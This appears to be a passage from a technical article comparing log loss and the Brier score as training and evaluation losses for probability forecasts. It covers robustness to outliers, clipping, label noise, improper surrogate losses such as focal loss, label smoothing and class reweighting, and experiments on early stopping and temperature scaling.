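One wrong label in 101 cases harms the log-loss fit nearly three times as much as ordinary sampling error did. The slope of the log loss with respect to the logit is never more than 1 in size, but it is multiplied by x, so a single case's pull on the fit can grow with the size of its feature. The Brier score's slope also contains the factor q(1 − q), which shrinks faster than x grows and so keeps the pull of any single case bounded. Dawid and colleagues call a score robust if it bounds influence in this way.

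Whether robustness is an advantage depends on whether the surprising case is a real outcome or a typing error, and neither loss can distinguish the two. If the outcome at x = 10 was truly a no, the model had given it a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so it is good evidence that the model is overconfident at the extreme. Training on log loss uses that evidence, while training on the Brier score practically ignores it.

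### Clipping

A wrong forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log loss, and recalibrating on the logit scale cannot fix this. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) fits a corrected logit of the form a + b × logit and notes that a forecast of 0 or 1 stays at 0 or 1 whatever a and b are. People forecast 0 or 1 fairly often. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters write, measured skill with the Brier score and remarked that a log-likelihood score would have required adjusting the forecasts of 0 and 1.

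The usual adjustment is clipping, which replaces any forecast below a small number ε by ε and any forecast above 1 − ε by 1 − ε. The largest possible log loss is then −ln ε, which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 34.5 for ε = 10⁻¹⁵. One wrong forecast of 0 among 1,000 cases adds 0.007 to the average with ε = 0.001 and 0.035 with ε = 10⁻¹⁵, so published log losses are comparable only if they use the same ε. Clipped log loss is still proper, but not strictly proper, because all forecasts below ε get the same loss.

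If forecasts are clipped during training, small changes in the logit don't change the loss once a forecast is below ε, so the slope is exactly zero. The most badly wrong cases then get no correction. The Brier score has a similar flat region, but its slope there is only close to zero. Replacing the model's output q with ε + (1 − 2ε)q avoids the problem, because the new output never reaches 0 or 1 and the loss keeps some slope everywhere.

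### Wrong labels throughout the data

Random label errors also change what the model is aiming at. If each label is flipped with probability α, an event with true probability p appears in the data with probability

α(1 − p) + (1 − α)p = α + (1 − 2α)p.

With 5% of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.059 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.941. Every strictly proper loss is lowest at the shifted probability, so Reid and Williamson conclude that none of them is robust to label noise. A flexible model with unlimited data learns the same wrong probabilities from the Brier score as from log loss. (They mention that one might even flip labels on purpose, since the shifted probabilities stay between α and 1 − α and log loss stays finite.)

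The Brier score's advantage appears when the model is rigid. The shifted probabilities level off at α and 1 − α, which a logistic curve through the origin cannot do, so label noise turns a correct logistic model into a misspecified one. In the example with x = 1 and x = 3, flipping 5% of labels lowers the best θ from 1 to 0.788 under log loss and to 0.819 under the Brier score. Measured against the true probabilities, the Brier regret is 0.0017 with log loss training and 0.0012 with Brier training. Brier training therefore removes about 30% of the regret, far less than with the single extreme outlier, because no forecast here is close enough to 1 for its errors to have almost no effect on the Brier fit.

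The harm to users depends on the cut-off. Label flips never move a probability across 0.5, so a model that learns the shifted probabilities exactly still makes the same decisions at that cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.1, 5% label noise leads to the wrong decision whenever the true probability is between 0.056 and 0.1.

If α is known, subtracting α from the forecast and dividing by 1 − 2α recovers the true probability, provided the model has learned the shifted probability. If the test labels contain the same errors, the correction will worsen the expected Brier score on those labels, even though it recovers the true probability.

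## Easier substitutes that do not reward true probabilities

Log loss and the Brier score are lowest at the same forecast, so a flexible model trained on either one approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. Many other training objectives are lowest at a different forecast, so more data and better optimisation bring the model closer to the wrong probabilities, and its Brier regret levels off above zero.

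The table shows what a model trained on each of several common targets would forecast for a case with a true probability of 0.7. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any forecast to any case, and an event that happens in 10% of all cases.

| Training target | Forecast at the optimum | Brier regret | Can one recover 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss or Brier score | 0.70 | 0 | No need |
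| Accuracy | anything above 0.5 | up to 0.09 | No |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 0.09 | No |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.578 | 0.015 | Yes, by a formula |
| Log loss with 10% label smoothing | 0.68 | 0.0004 | Yes, by a formula |
| Log loss with ninefold weight on yes cases | 0.955 | 0.065 | Yes, by a formula |
| AUC (ranking) | anything that keeps the ranking | up to 0.49 | Yes, with held-out data |
| Calibration error | 0.10, for example | 0.36 | No |

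### Accuracy and hinge loss

Accuracy is one minus the error rate. Maximising it requires only that the forecast fall on the right side of 0.5, and it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Hinge loss is a classic replacement. It is the training loss of the support vector machine, a classifier that outputs a score s and predicts yes when s is positive. The loss is max(0, 1 − s) if the event happens and max(0, 1 + s) if it does not. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

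p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 − (2p − 1)s.

For s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is a straight line in s, so its minimum is at one end: s = 1 when p is above 0.5, and s = −1 when p is below 0.5. If we convert the score to a forecast with q = (1 + s)/2, the hinge loss on this range equals twice the absolute difference |y − q|, so minimizing the expected absolute difference also drives forecasts to 0 or 1.

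Recalibration cannot separate cases with different probabilities if hinge loss gives them the same score. Suppose two equally common groups of cases have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Both get an optimal hinge score of 1, and the best single probability to assign to that score is 0.75, which leaves a Brier regret of 0.0225. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows that optimal hinge scores do not identify the probability on any interval.

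They also show that hinge loss, in exchange, lets a support vector machine keep fewer of its training cases. The machine needs only its support vectors, the cases that affect its decisions. Under suitable conditions, a machine trained with hinge loss keeps 20% of the cases with p = 0.9 in the long run. With squared hinge loss, the optimal score is s = 2p − 1, which gives p exactly, but the machine keeps every case whose outcome is uncertain. A blend of one third squared and two thirds plain hinge loss lies in between. For p between 1/4 and 3/4, its optimal score is s = 4p − 2, so a score of 0.8 means a probability of 0.7. Above 3/4, every case gets a score of 1, and the machine keeps 40% of the cases with p = 0.9.

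In practice, support vector machines do not reach this limit, and their scores are graded. Platt scaling can therefore turn these scores into usable probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to them, but the theory does not guarantee that the scores will stay graded with more data.

### Focal loss and label smoothing

Focal loss multiplies log loss by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for detecting objects in images, to concentrate training on difficult cases. With γ = 2, focal loss is 1% of log loss when r = 0.9 and 25% when r = 0.5.

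Setting the slope of the expected focal loss to zero gives the true odds in terms of the forecast:

p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^γ × [q − γ(1 − q) ln(1 − q)] / [(1 − q) − γq ln q].

With γ = 2 and q = 0.578, the right-hand side is about 2.3, which is the odds for a probability of 0.7. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) that the optimal forecast still gives the most probable class the highest probability. For yes/no events, that forecast is too close to 0.5 unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. With many classes, it can also be overconfident. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) also finds that the optimum generally differs from the true distribution.

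The formula can also recover the probability from the model's forecast, without further data. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, do this by splitting focal loss into a fixed, invertible map and a proper loss. In their example, 80 of 100 identical training cases are yes, and focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a forecast just above 0.62. For yes/no events, they find that the map is almost the same as temperature scaling, with every logit multiplied by about 0.95γ + 0.85. For γ = 2 that factor is 2.75, which changes a forecast of 0.578 to 0.704. This approximation works less well with more classes. In a three-class simulation by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, temperature scaling left a large error, while the exact map removed almost all of it.

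Label smoothing keeps log loss but softens the training labels. With two classes and α = 0.1, a yes becomes 0.95 and a no becomes 0.05. If the true probability is p, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is then (1 − α)p + α/2, so a true probability of 0.7 gives a prediction of 0.68. Flipping 5% of the labels at random would have the same effect. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimum for K classes as (1 − α)p + α/K, so subtracting α/K and dividing by 1 − α recovers p.

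### Reweighted and resampled classes

When yes cases are rare, developers often give each of them a larger weight, k, in the log loss. The expected loss becomes −kp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at

q = kp/(kp + 1 − p).

The optimal forecast now has odds equal to k times the true odds. If 10% of cases are yes, balancing the classes requires k = 9. A case with a true probability of 0.7 then gets a forecast of 0.955, and one with a true probability of 0.1 gets 0.5. Random oversampling, which duplicates yes cases until there are nine times as many, has the same optimum. So does random undersampling, which keeps one in nine of the no cases.

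Solving for p gives the correction:

p = q/(q + k(1 − q)).

It turns 0.9545 back into 0.70 and 0.5 back into 0.10. On the logit scale it subtracts ln k, here 2.20, from every forecast.

Developers usually rebalance because the original model rarely forecasts more than 0.5 and so misses most yes cases. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would flag the same cases as reweighting, since a forecast of 0.5 after reweighting corresponds to 0.1 before. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested resampling on logistic regression. Resampling made the models greatly overestimate risk and did not improve their ranking of cases. Changing the cut-off gave the same balance between missed cases and false alarms. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the class ratio to suit given error costs, but argues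 that doing so has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on resampled versions of ten clinical data sets covering about 600,000 patients. The median increase in the Brier score was between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the resampling method. Their results for coronary artery disease closely match the correction formula. Because 11.1% of the patients had the disease, balancing the classes should raise the logits by ln(88.9/11.1) = 2.08. The calibration intercept, which measures the shift needed to correct the forecasts, was −2.08 after oversampling and −2.12 after undersampling, compared with 0.05 for the original model. The Brier score rose from 0.089 to 0.201 with oversampling and 0.212 with undersampling.

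The formula is less reliable for SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial yes cases between neighbouring real ones. In the same study's data on undiagnosed diabetes, the expected shift was 3.18. The XGBoost model's intercept was −3.27 after random oversampling but only −1.81 after SMOTE, so subtracting 3.18 would have overcorrected the SMOTE model. Liu (2026) explains in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that SMOTE changes which yes cases the model sees as well as how many. The factor k then varies from case to case in an unknown way, so one has to recalibrate on real data.

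Liu compared the methods on five data sets with two kinds of tree ensemble:

| Training | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.113 | 0.861 |
| Random oversampling | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| SMOTE | 0.114 | 0.867 |
| Random undersampling | 0.177 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.108 | 0.848 |

Recalibration repaired the damage from SMOTE, but the last row does not show that SMOTE helped, because Liu did not recalibrate the model trained on the original data. In the most imbalanced data set, with 70 no cases for every yes, undersampling raised the average gap between forecast and frequency from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, since another sample of that size gave 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the effect of small size cannot be separated from that of the changed class ratio.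 The ratio alone could explain most of the gap, because a model that learned nothing from balanced data would forecast 0.5 for an event that happens 1.4% of the time.

Even after undersampling, the formula corrects only the shift, not the model's other errors. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, examine a common alternative, fitting a logistic curve to the forecasts. They prove that the usual version, which takes the forecast itself as input, cannot correct a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly. Using the forecast's logit as input solves that problem. For models with other errors, they recommend a more flexible curve that also takes the logit as input.

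None of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports a calibration measure, which helps explain why the practice persists. Scores computed only on the rare class can also hide the harm. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) finds that extra weight on positive labels in clinical data lowers the Brier score of the positive cases but raises the overall score. For example, if reweighting moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.5 for events with a true probability of 0.1, the Brier score of the positive cases falls from 0.81 to 0.25, but the average over all cases rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

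### Ranking and calibration error as targets

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random yes case has a higher forecast than a random no case, with ties counting one half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so any strictly increasing distortion leaves it unchanged. Forecaster A from the earlier comparison, who gives calibrated forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, has an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.160. Changing the 0.2 forecasts to 0.97 and the 0.8 forecasts to 0.98 leaves the AUC at 0.80 but raises the Brier score to 0.473.

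Andersen and colleagues' models of sepsis survival show the same effect on real data. Resampling left the AUC at 0.70 but raised the Brier score from 0.067 to about 0.225.

A model with the best possible AUC ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities, so some nondecreasing function converts its scores into those probabilities. One can estimate this function from held-out outcomes, for example with isotonic calibration.

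Calibration error has the opposite weakness, because always forecasting the base rate brings it to zero. Suppose the true probabilities in two groups are 0.2 and 0.8, and forecaster A gives 0.15 and 0.85. The calibration error is then 0.0025 and the Brier score 0.1625. A constant forecast of 0.5 has no calibration error but a Brier score of 0.25. A developer who selected models by calibration error alone would choose the constant forecast, and no recalibration could then separate the two groups.

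### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. The first two are useful here.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. A team that picks the best of a hundred models by AUC selects partly for luck in the test sample, and does not select for correctly scaled forecasts. In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at its extremes. Hinge loss is an example. Suppose two equally common kinds of case have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. Each kind has its own score, which starts at 0 and moves down the slope of the expected hinge loss with a step size of 0.05.

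| Steps | Forecast (truth 0.7) | Forecast (truth 0.9) | Hinge loss | Brier regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.050 |

The hinge loss falls throughout training, but the Brier regret reaches zero after 20 steps and then rises. At step 20 the forecasts exactly equal the true probabilities p, because each score moves at a rate proportional to 2p − 1. With further training, the forecasts lose the information about p that they held at that step.

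With log loss, by contrast, if the model can express the true probabilities, driving log-loss regret towards zero also drives Brier regret towards zero. Focal loss, label smoothing and reweighting do not fit Manheim and Garrabrant's categories of Goodhart's law well. Their optimum is a forecast displaced from the true probabilities, and more optimisation brings the model closer to that forecast without making the displacement grow indefinitely. More optimisation also makes it more accurate to correct the displacement by formula, because the correction formulas hold exactly only at the optimum. The adversarial category does not apply to a loss function, because it requires someone with their own aims, such as a forecaster who hedges.

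### When an improper loss helps

All of these optima assume unlimited data. On a small sample, a loss that pulls forecasts towards 0.5 can offset overfitting. Suppose a model sees n cases of one kind, with a true probability of 0.7. Log loss gives the observed frequency as the forecast, with an average Brier regret of p(1 − p)/n. Label smoothing shrinks the random part of the error but adds a fixed bias:

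(1 − α)² p(1 − p)/n + α²(p − ½)².

With α = 0.1 and ten cases, smoothing lowers the regret from 0.0210 to 0.0174. With 1,000 cases, it raises the regret from 0.0002 to 0.0006. The regret is the same with and without smoothing at about 100 cases. For an event with a probability of 0.99, smoothing raises the regret even with a single case, because there is little noise to remove.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues found a similar pattern with focal loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The γ with the lowest calibration error was 0 (plain log loss) for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. Training the 110-layer network on a tenth of the data raised the best γ to 3. Applying the exact correction map to the 110-layer network trained on all the data made calibration worse, because it removed the underconfidence that was offsetting the overfitting. However,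 focal loss did not improve calibration on a larger set of house-number images, and log loss did better on most of 30 further data sets.

Temperature scaling can provide some of the same advantage without focal loss. Komisarenko and Kull report from earlier experiments that image classifiers trained on log loss often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3, whereas those trained on focal loss often need one close to 1. Focal loss therefore seems to build in a correction that temperature scaling can make after training, using held-out data to choose the amount. Still, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), focal loss and label smoothing remain among the most popular ways of improving calibration during training.

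Researchers have also tried label smoothing on language models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that open models became much less calibrated after instruction tuning. Smoothing helped preserve calibration, but it had far less effect in some settings, which they link to the models' hidden size and vocabulary size. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same decline in every language tested and also tried smoothing as a remedy.

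Xia and colleagues report that label smoothing does harm that calibration measures can miss. They trained image classifiers with different amounts of smoothing and let each one decline the cases in which it was least confident. The smoothed models were worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and more smoothing made them worse still, although in theory smoothing keeps the order of the top probabilities and so should not affect which cases a model declines. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed models had to decline almost every case to keep errors to 1% of the answers they gave.

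The cause is in the training gradients, where smoothing adds a downward push of α(c − 1/K) on the largest logit compared with plain log loss. Here c is the probability that the model's answer is correct. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.0999 when the answer is certainly right and practically zero when it is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers the model's confidence most where confidence is justified. Subtracting α/K and dividing by 1 − α cannot fix this because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. Xia and colleagues recovered the lost performance by normalising each case's logits by their overall size, which can change the order.

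## What controlled experiments on classifiers show

An experiment isolates the effect of the training loss only if it keeps the model, data, stopping rule and any recalibration the same. Experiments that do this and also report the Brier score seem to be rare. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure something related to the Brier score, or that vary only the stopping point.

### Squared loss against log loss in neural networks

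The largest comparison measured mainly accuracy. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) trained networks with log loss and with squared loss on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and image classification. They averaged five runs from different random starting points. Squared loss did at least as well on 22 of the 28 tasks, including 12 of the 14 language tasks and 7 of the 8 speech tasks. Four of those 19 language and speech results were ties.

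Most differences were small. On a set of movie reviews, for example, accuracy was 94.0% with squared loss and 93.9% with log loss. Squared loss had its largest advantage in a small network that classified whether two sentences meant the same, where accuracy was 73.2% with squared loss and 69.4% with log loss. Its largest disadvantage was in EfficientNet, an image classifier, where accuracy was 74.6% with squared loss and 77.0% with log loss.

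If anything, the set-up favoured log loss, because Hui and Belkin took their settings from published work that had tuned them for log loss. They changed only the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, the scale of the squared loss. Squared loss kept most of its lead even when they limited it to the number of passes through the data that worked best for log loss. Its results also varied less between starting points on 21 of the 28 tasks.

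Accuracy is a poor guide to the Brier score, and Hui and Belkin did not study calibration. For squared loss, they also removed the softmax, the final step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. Without it, an output can be negative or greater than 1, so their squared loss was not the Brier score of a probability forecast. They found that the softmax seemed to hinder training with squared loss, as one would expect because the Brier score has flat regions as a function of the logit. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained this way would still learn the true probabilities without the softmax.

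The rescaling for many classes breaks this link. On the tasks with 1,000 classes, Hui and Belkin changed the target for the correct class from 1 to 30 and multiplied its squared error by 15. For a class with probability p, the best output is then

30 × 15p/(15p + 1 − p).

Dividing by 30 distorts the forecast in the same way as weighting yes cases fifteenfold would under log loss. A true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.625. The correction formula for reweighted classes would recover the true probability, but the uncorrected outputs would have a poor Brier score if used as probabilities.

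Hui and Belkin cite two older comparisons with different results. Kline and Berardi (2005) used both losses to train very small networks, with at most five nodes per layer, to estimate class probabilities, and argued that log loss did better. Golik and colleagues (2013) compared the losses on one speech task and one handwriting task, and found that squared error did better when pre-training had given the network a good starting point. That would make sense if squared error's main weakness were slow progress from badly wrong forecasts.

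### A comparison that reports the Brier score

Habib (2025), in *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning*, trained networks on log loss and on the Brier score, and reported the Brier score of each. The networks forecast the winners of games in the American college basketball tournaments from team ratings, tournament seeds and similar features. They were an LSTM, which reads its inputs in sequence, and a Transformer, which compares all its inputs at once.

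| Network | Trained on | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Log loss | 0.7331 | 0.8317 | 0.1617 |
| LSTM | Brier score | 0.7280 | 0.8274 | 0.1589 |
| Transformer | Log loss | 0.7363 | 0.8473 | 0.1638 |
| Transformer | Brier score | 0.7295 | 0.8426 | 0.1609 |

Brier training improved the Brier score by about 0.003 in both networks, or just under 2%, but slightly worsened accuracy and AUC, so the improvement probably came from better calibration. Habib reports the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies in two tables with different values. For the LSTM, Brier training reduced the gap from 4.1 to 2.3 percentage points in one table and from 5.8 to 3.2 in the other. If the gap were the same size at every forecast, the calibration part of the Brier score would fall by 0.0012 or 0.0023, a large share of the total gain of 0.0028.

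Recalibrating the log-loss networks might have achieved much of the same gain. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Wang and co-authors, who found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it.

Habib's figures are weak evidence. The text gives the Transformer's Brier scores as 0.1667 and 0.1602, which differ from those in the table. Habib also kept the version of each network with the best validation score on its own training loss, so the stopping rule changed along with the loss. The sample may also have been small, because Habib tuned the networks on the 2024 season, and one year's men's and women's tournaments have about 130 games. If the reported scores come from those games, and the two LSTMs' forecasts typically differ by 0.05, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard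 error of about 0.003, which is as large as the gain.

### Calibrating a speaker recogniser

Sampling error was much less of a problem for Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*. They worked with a system that judges whether a recording contains the voice of a particular person. It gives each recording a raw score s, and they recalibrated this score with the formula

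ℓ = As + B.

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the person is speaking than if someone else is. They fitted the two numbers A and B to about 120 million scores from recordings of 2,019 speakers. They tested the result on about 80 million trials from a 2012 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute.

NIST's criterion was the average loss from decisions at two cut-offs, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 99 and 999. These cut-offs suit users for whom a false alarm is very harmful. Brümmer and Doddington chose A and B by minimising log loss, the Brier score, or an asymmetric loss with threshold weight 2/(1 − c), which emphasises high cut-offs. With each loss, they also varied the prior probability that the person is speaking.

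At their best settings, the Brier score and the asymmetric loss both gave a lower cost than log loss. They also worked well over a wider range of priors. A fourth loss, which penalises confident errors even more heavily than log loss, did very badly. Brümmer and Doddington attribute this to outliers.

The threshold weights account for the Brier score's advantage. In one comparison, the prior was about 0.3%, or log-odds of −5.74. At that prior, log loss spreads its weight almost evenly over ℓ from 0 to 5.74, while the Brier weight peaks near 5. NIST's two cut-offs are at 4.59 and 6.91, so the Brier fit concentrates on roughly the right region. The log-loss fit was more accurate at lower values of ℓ, which NIST's criterion ignores. A straight line could not be accurate in both regions, just as a misspecified logistic model cannot fit every group of cases.

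Isotonic calibration is more flexible than the straight-line formula, requiring only that ℓ never fall as s rises. On the data used to fit it, the same function minimises every proper loss, so log loss and the Brier score give the same fit. Brümmer and Doddington fitted such a function to their training scores, and on the test trials it performed very similarly to the best straight-line fit.

They warn that the advantage over log loss may not hold with small calibration sets, other recognisers or other cut-offs. They also expect a greater risk of overfitting when the Brier score is used to train a whole recogniser instead of two numbers, because it concentrates on a narrower range of cut-offs. Their target was a cost at two cut-offs, so we cannot tell from the experiment which loss would have given the better Brier score.

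### Predicting another model's score

In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025), the quadratic score was an unusual kind of target, because it was the quantity an assessor had to predict. An assessor is a model that predicts how well another model will score on a particular case, without seeing that model's answer. Someone might use it to decide which of several models should handle a question.

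The researchers trained 255 tree-based models with different settings on each of ten classification datasets. For every test case, they recorded the probability r that each model gave to the correct answer. They then trained other models, called assessors, to predict these models' scores. Some assessors predicted the quadratic score directly. For two classes, this score is 1 − 2(1 − r)², or one minus twice the Brier score, so predicting one is equivalent to predicting the other. Other assessors predicted the log score, ln r, and a formula converted their predictions into quadratic scores.

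Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that the assessors trained on the log score often did better at predicting the quadratic score, on "8 out 10 datasets". They score each dataset as 1 for a significant win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a significant loss, then add up the scores. The 8 is almost certainly this total rather than a count of wins, because another entry in the same set of results is −4. A total of 8 could mean eight wins and two ties, or nine wins and one loss. The second seems more likely, because they report that the log score was a poor substitute on one dataset, Higgs.

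They judged significance by whether two 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and calculated the intervals by resampling the data. Each test case appears once for every model. If the resampling treated these rows as independent, the intervals are too narrow and some of the wins may be ties.

The measure of success was Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on whether the assessor puts the scores in the right order. Converting a predicted log score into a quadratic score never changes the order, so any bias the conversion introduces does not affect the correlation.

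The bias can be large. Suppose an assessor cannot distinguish two cases in which the correct answer received probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it predicts the average log score for both, that prediction converts to a probability of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.49, but the actual average Brier score is 0.41. For another pair, with probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0, the converted prediction is 0.05 and the actual average is 0.08. The assessor ranks the two pairs correctly but overestimates the first Brier score and underestimates the second. Training it with squared error on the Brier score itself would target the correct averages. The ranking may be enough for choosing the better of two models, but a user who needs the expected Brier score would have to recalibrate the converted predictions.

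These assessors also differ from classifiers trained on log loss in that they use regression to predict another model's log score. The result is therefore evidence about transforming a regression target, and it does not show that a classifier trained on log loss will have a better Brier score.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the log score helps because it gives more weight to the rare cases in which a model gave the correct answer a low probability. On Higgs, where the probabilities clustered around 0.5, this may have hurt. In a parallel experiment on models that predict numbers, the best substitute for squared error was a measure that levels off for large errors, and they suggest that it helped by giving less weight to outliers. They offer both explanations after seeing the results, and the explanations attribute the benefit to opposite changes in how large errors are weighted.

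### Why log loss can rise while a classifier improves

A developer who trains on log loss still has to decide when to stop. Guo and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *On calibration of modern neural networks* (2017). According to Berta and colleagues, that paper found that modern networks are often badly calibrated, and that log loss on new cases starts to get worse earlier in training than accuracy does.

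Both measures can be right, because they respond to different changes in the model. Suppose that early in training a classifier gives each answer it chooses a probability of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. Later it is right 85% of the time but overconfident, giving each chosen answer a probability of 0.99.

| Version | Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Log loss after recalibration | Brier score after recalibration |
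|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| Late | 0.99 | 85% | 0.699 | 0.147 | 0.423 | 0.128 |

A developer who chose by log loss would keep the early version. But the late version has the better Brier score even without recalibration, and dividing its logits by 2.65 makes it better on both scores. Its refinement error is lower throughout, and its log loss before recalibration is higher only because of calibration error, which is easy to remove.

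Berta and colleagues argue that calibration error often rises during training while refinement error is still falling. A network that already separates its training cases well can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, but that confidence is excessive on new cases. As a result, log loss on new cases usually reaches its minimum when neither error is at its lowest. They recommend choosing the epoch, or pass through the training data, with the lowest refinement error and removing the calibration error afterwards.

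### Temperature scaling as a stopping criterion

To follow this advice, a developer has to estimate refinement error during training. Berta and colleagues prove that, for any proper loss, no remapping of the forecasts can bring the expected loss below the refinement error. A developer can therefore recalibrate the model, then use the remaining loss to estimate refinement error and the drop in loss to estimate calibration error.

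The choice of relabelling matters, because trying every possible function on a finite validation set would badly overfit it. Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which has only one number to fit. The procedure has four steps:

1. After each epoch, compute the model's forecasts on the validation set.
2. Find the temperature that gives these forecasts the lowest log loss, and record that loss.
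3. At the end of training, keep the epoch with the lowest recorded loss.
4. Apply temperature scaling to that version of the model.

Step 2 has to be fast because it runs after every epoch. Log loss is convex in 1/T, so its slope changes sign only once, and repeatedly halving the search interval finds the minimum. Berta and colleagues used 30 halvings. If the model classifies every validation case correctly, the best temperature is zero, which would make every forecast 0 or 1. They prevented this by mixing in the uniform forecast with weight 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of validation cases.

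They fit the temperature and measure the loss on the same validation cases, which makes the loss estimate slightly optimistic. Using separate parts of the validation set for the two steps worked equally well in their tests, perhaps because fitting a single parameter causes little overfitting.

They also analyse a simple case in which temperature scaling measures refinement error exactly. The features of yes cases and no cases follow bell curves with the same spread but different centres, and the two classes are equally common. The performance of a logistic model without an intercept depends on two quantities, which they call expertise and confidence. Expertise measures how well the direction of the model's weights separates the classes, and confidence measures the size of the weights. The model is calibrated when the two are equal. A model with an expertise of 2 makes errors in 16% of cases.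 If its confidence is 4, its logits are twice as large as they should be, and dividing them by a temperature of 2 calibrates every forecast.

In this case, refinement error depends only on expertise and falls as expertise rises under every proper loss, so log loss and the Brier score agree on which version is best after recalibration. They do not agree in general, since they ranked forecasters A and B from the earlier comparison differently even though both forecasters were calibrated.

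Berta and colleagues then varied the penalty on large weights, which plays a role similar to the length of training. Calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different penalties. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then recalibrating lowered log loss by 2% in one example and by as much as 25% in others. As the penalty decreases, calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, while refinement error usually does so when there are a few good features among many poor ones.

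### Results on images

Berta and colleagues tested the procedure with two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet. They trained each network ten times on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes instead of 10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each run lasted 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training images held out for validation. They chose the best epoch by four measures and applied temperature scaling to every chosen model.

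The table gives the average Brier score on the test images, halved to match the scale used so far.

| Network and images | Stopped on log loss | Stopped on Brier score | Stopped on accuracy | Stopped on log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0400 | 0.0365 | 0.0370 | 0.0370 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.1835 | 0.1835 | 0.1830 | 0.1830 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.0240 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 0.0240 |
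| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.0305 | 0.0280 | 0.0280 | 0.0280 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.1500 | 0.1490 | 0.1500 | 0.1490 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.0215 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |

On CIFAR-10, using the Brier score instead of log loss to decide when to stop training lowered the Brier score by 8% to 9%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either network. Accuracy also rose by half a percentage point, so the later epochs separated the classes better. All the models in the table had been recalibrated, so recalibration could not make up for stopping too early. On the other two datasets, the choice of stopping measure hardly affected the Brier score.

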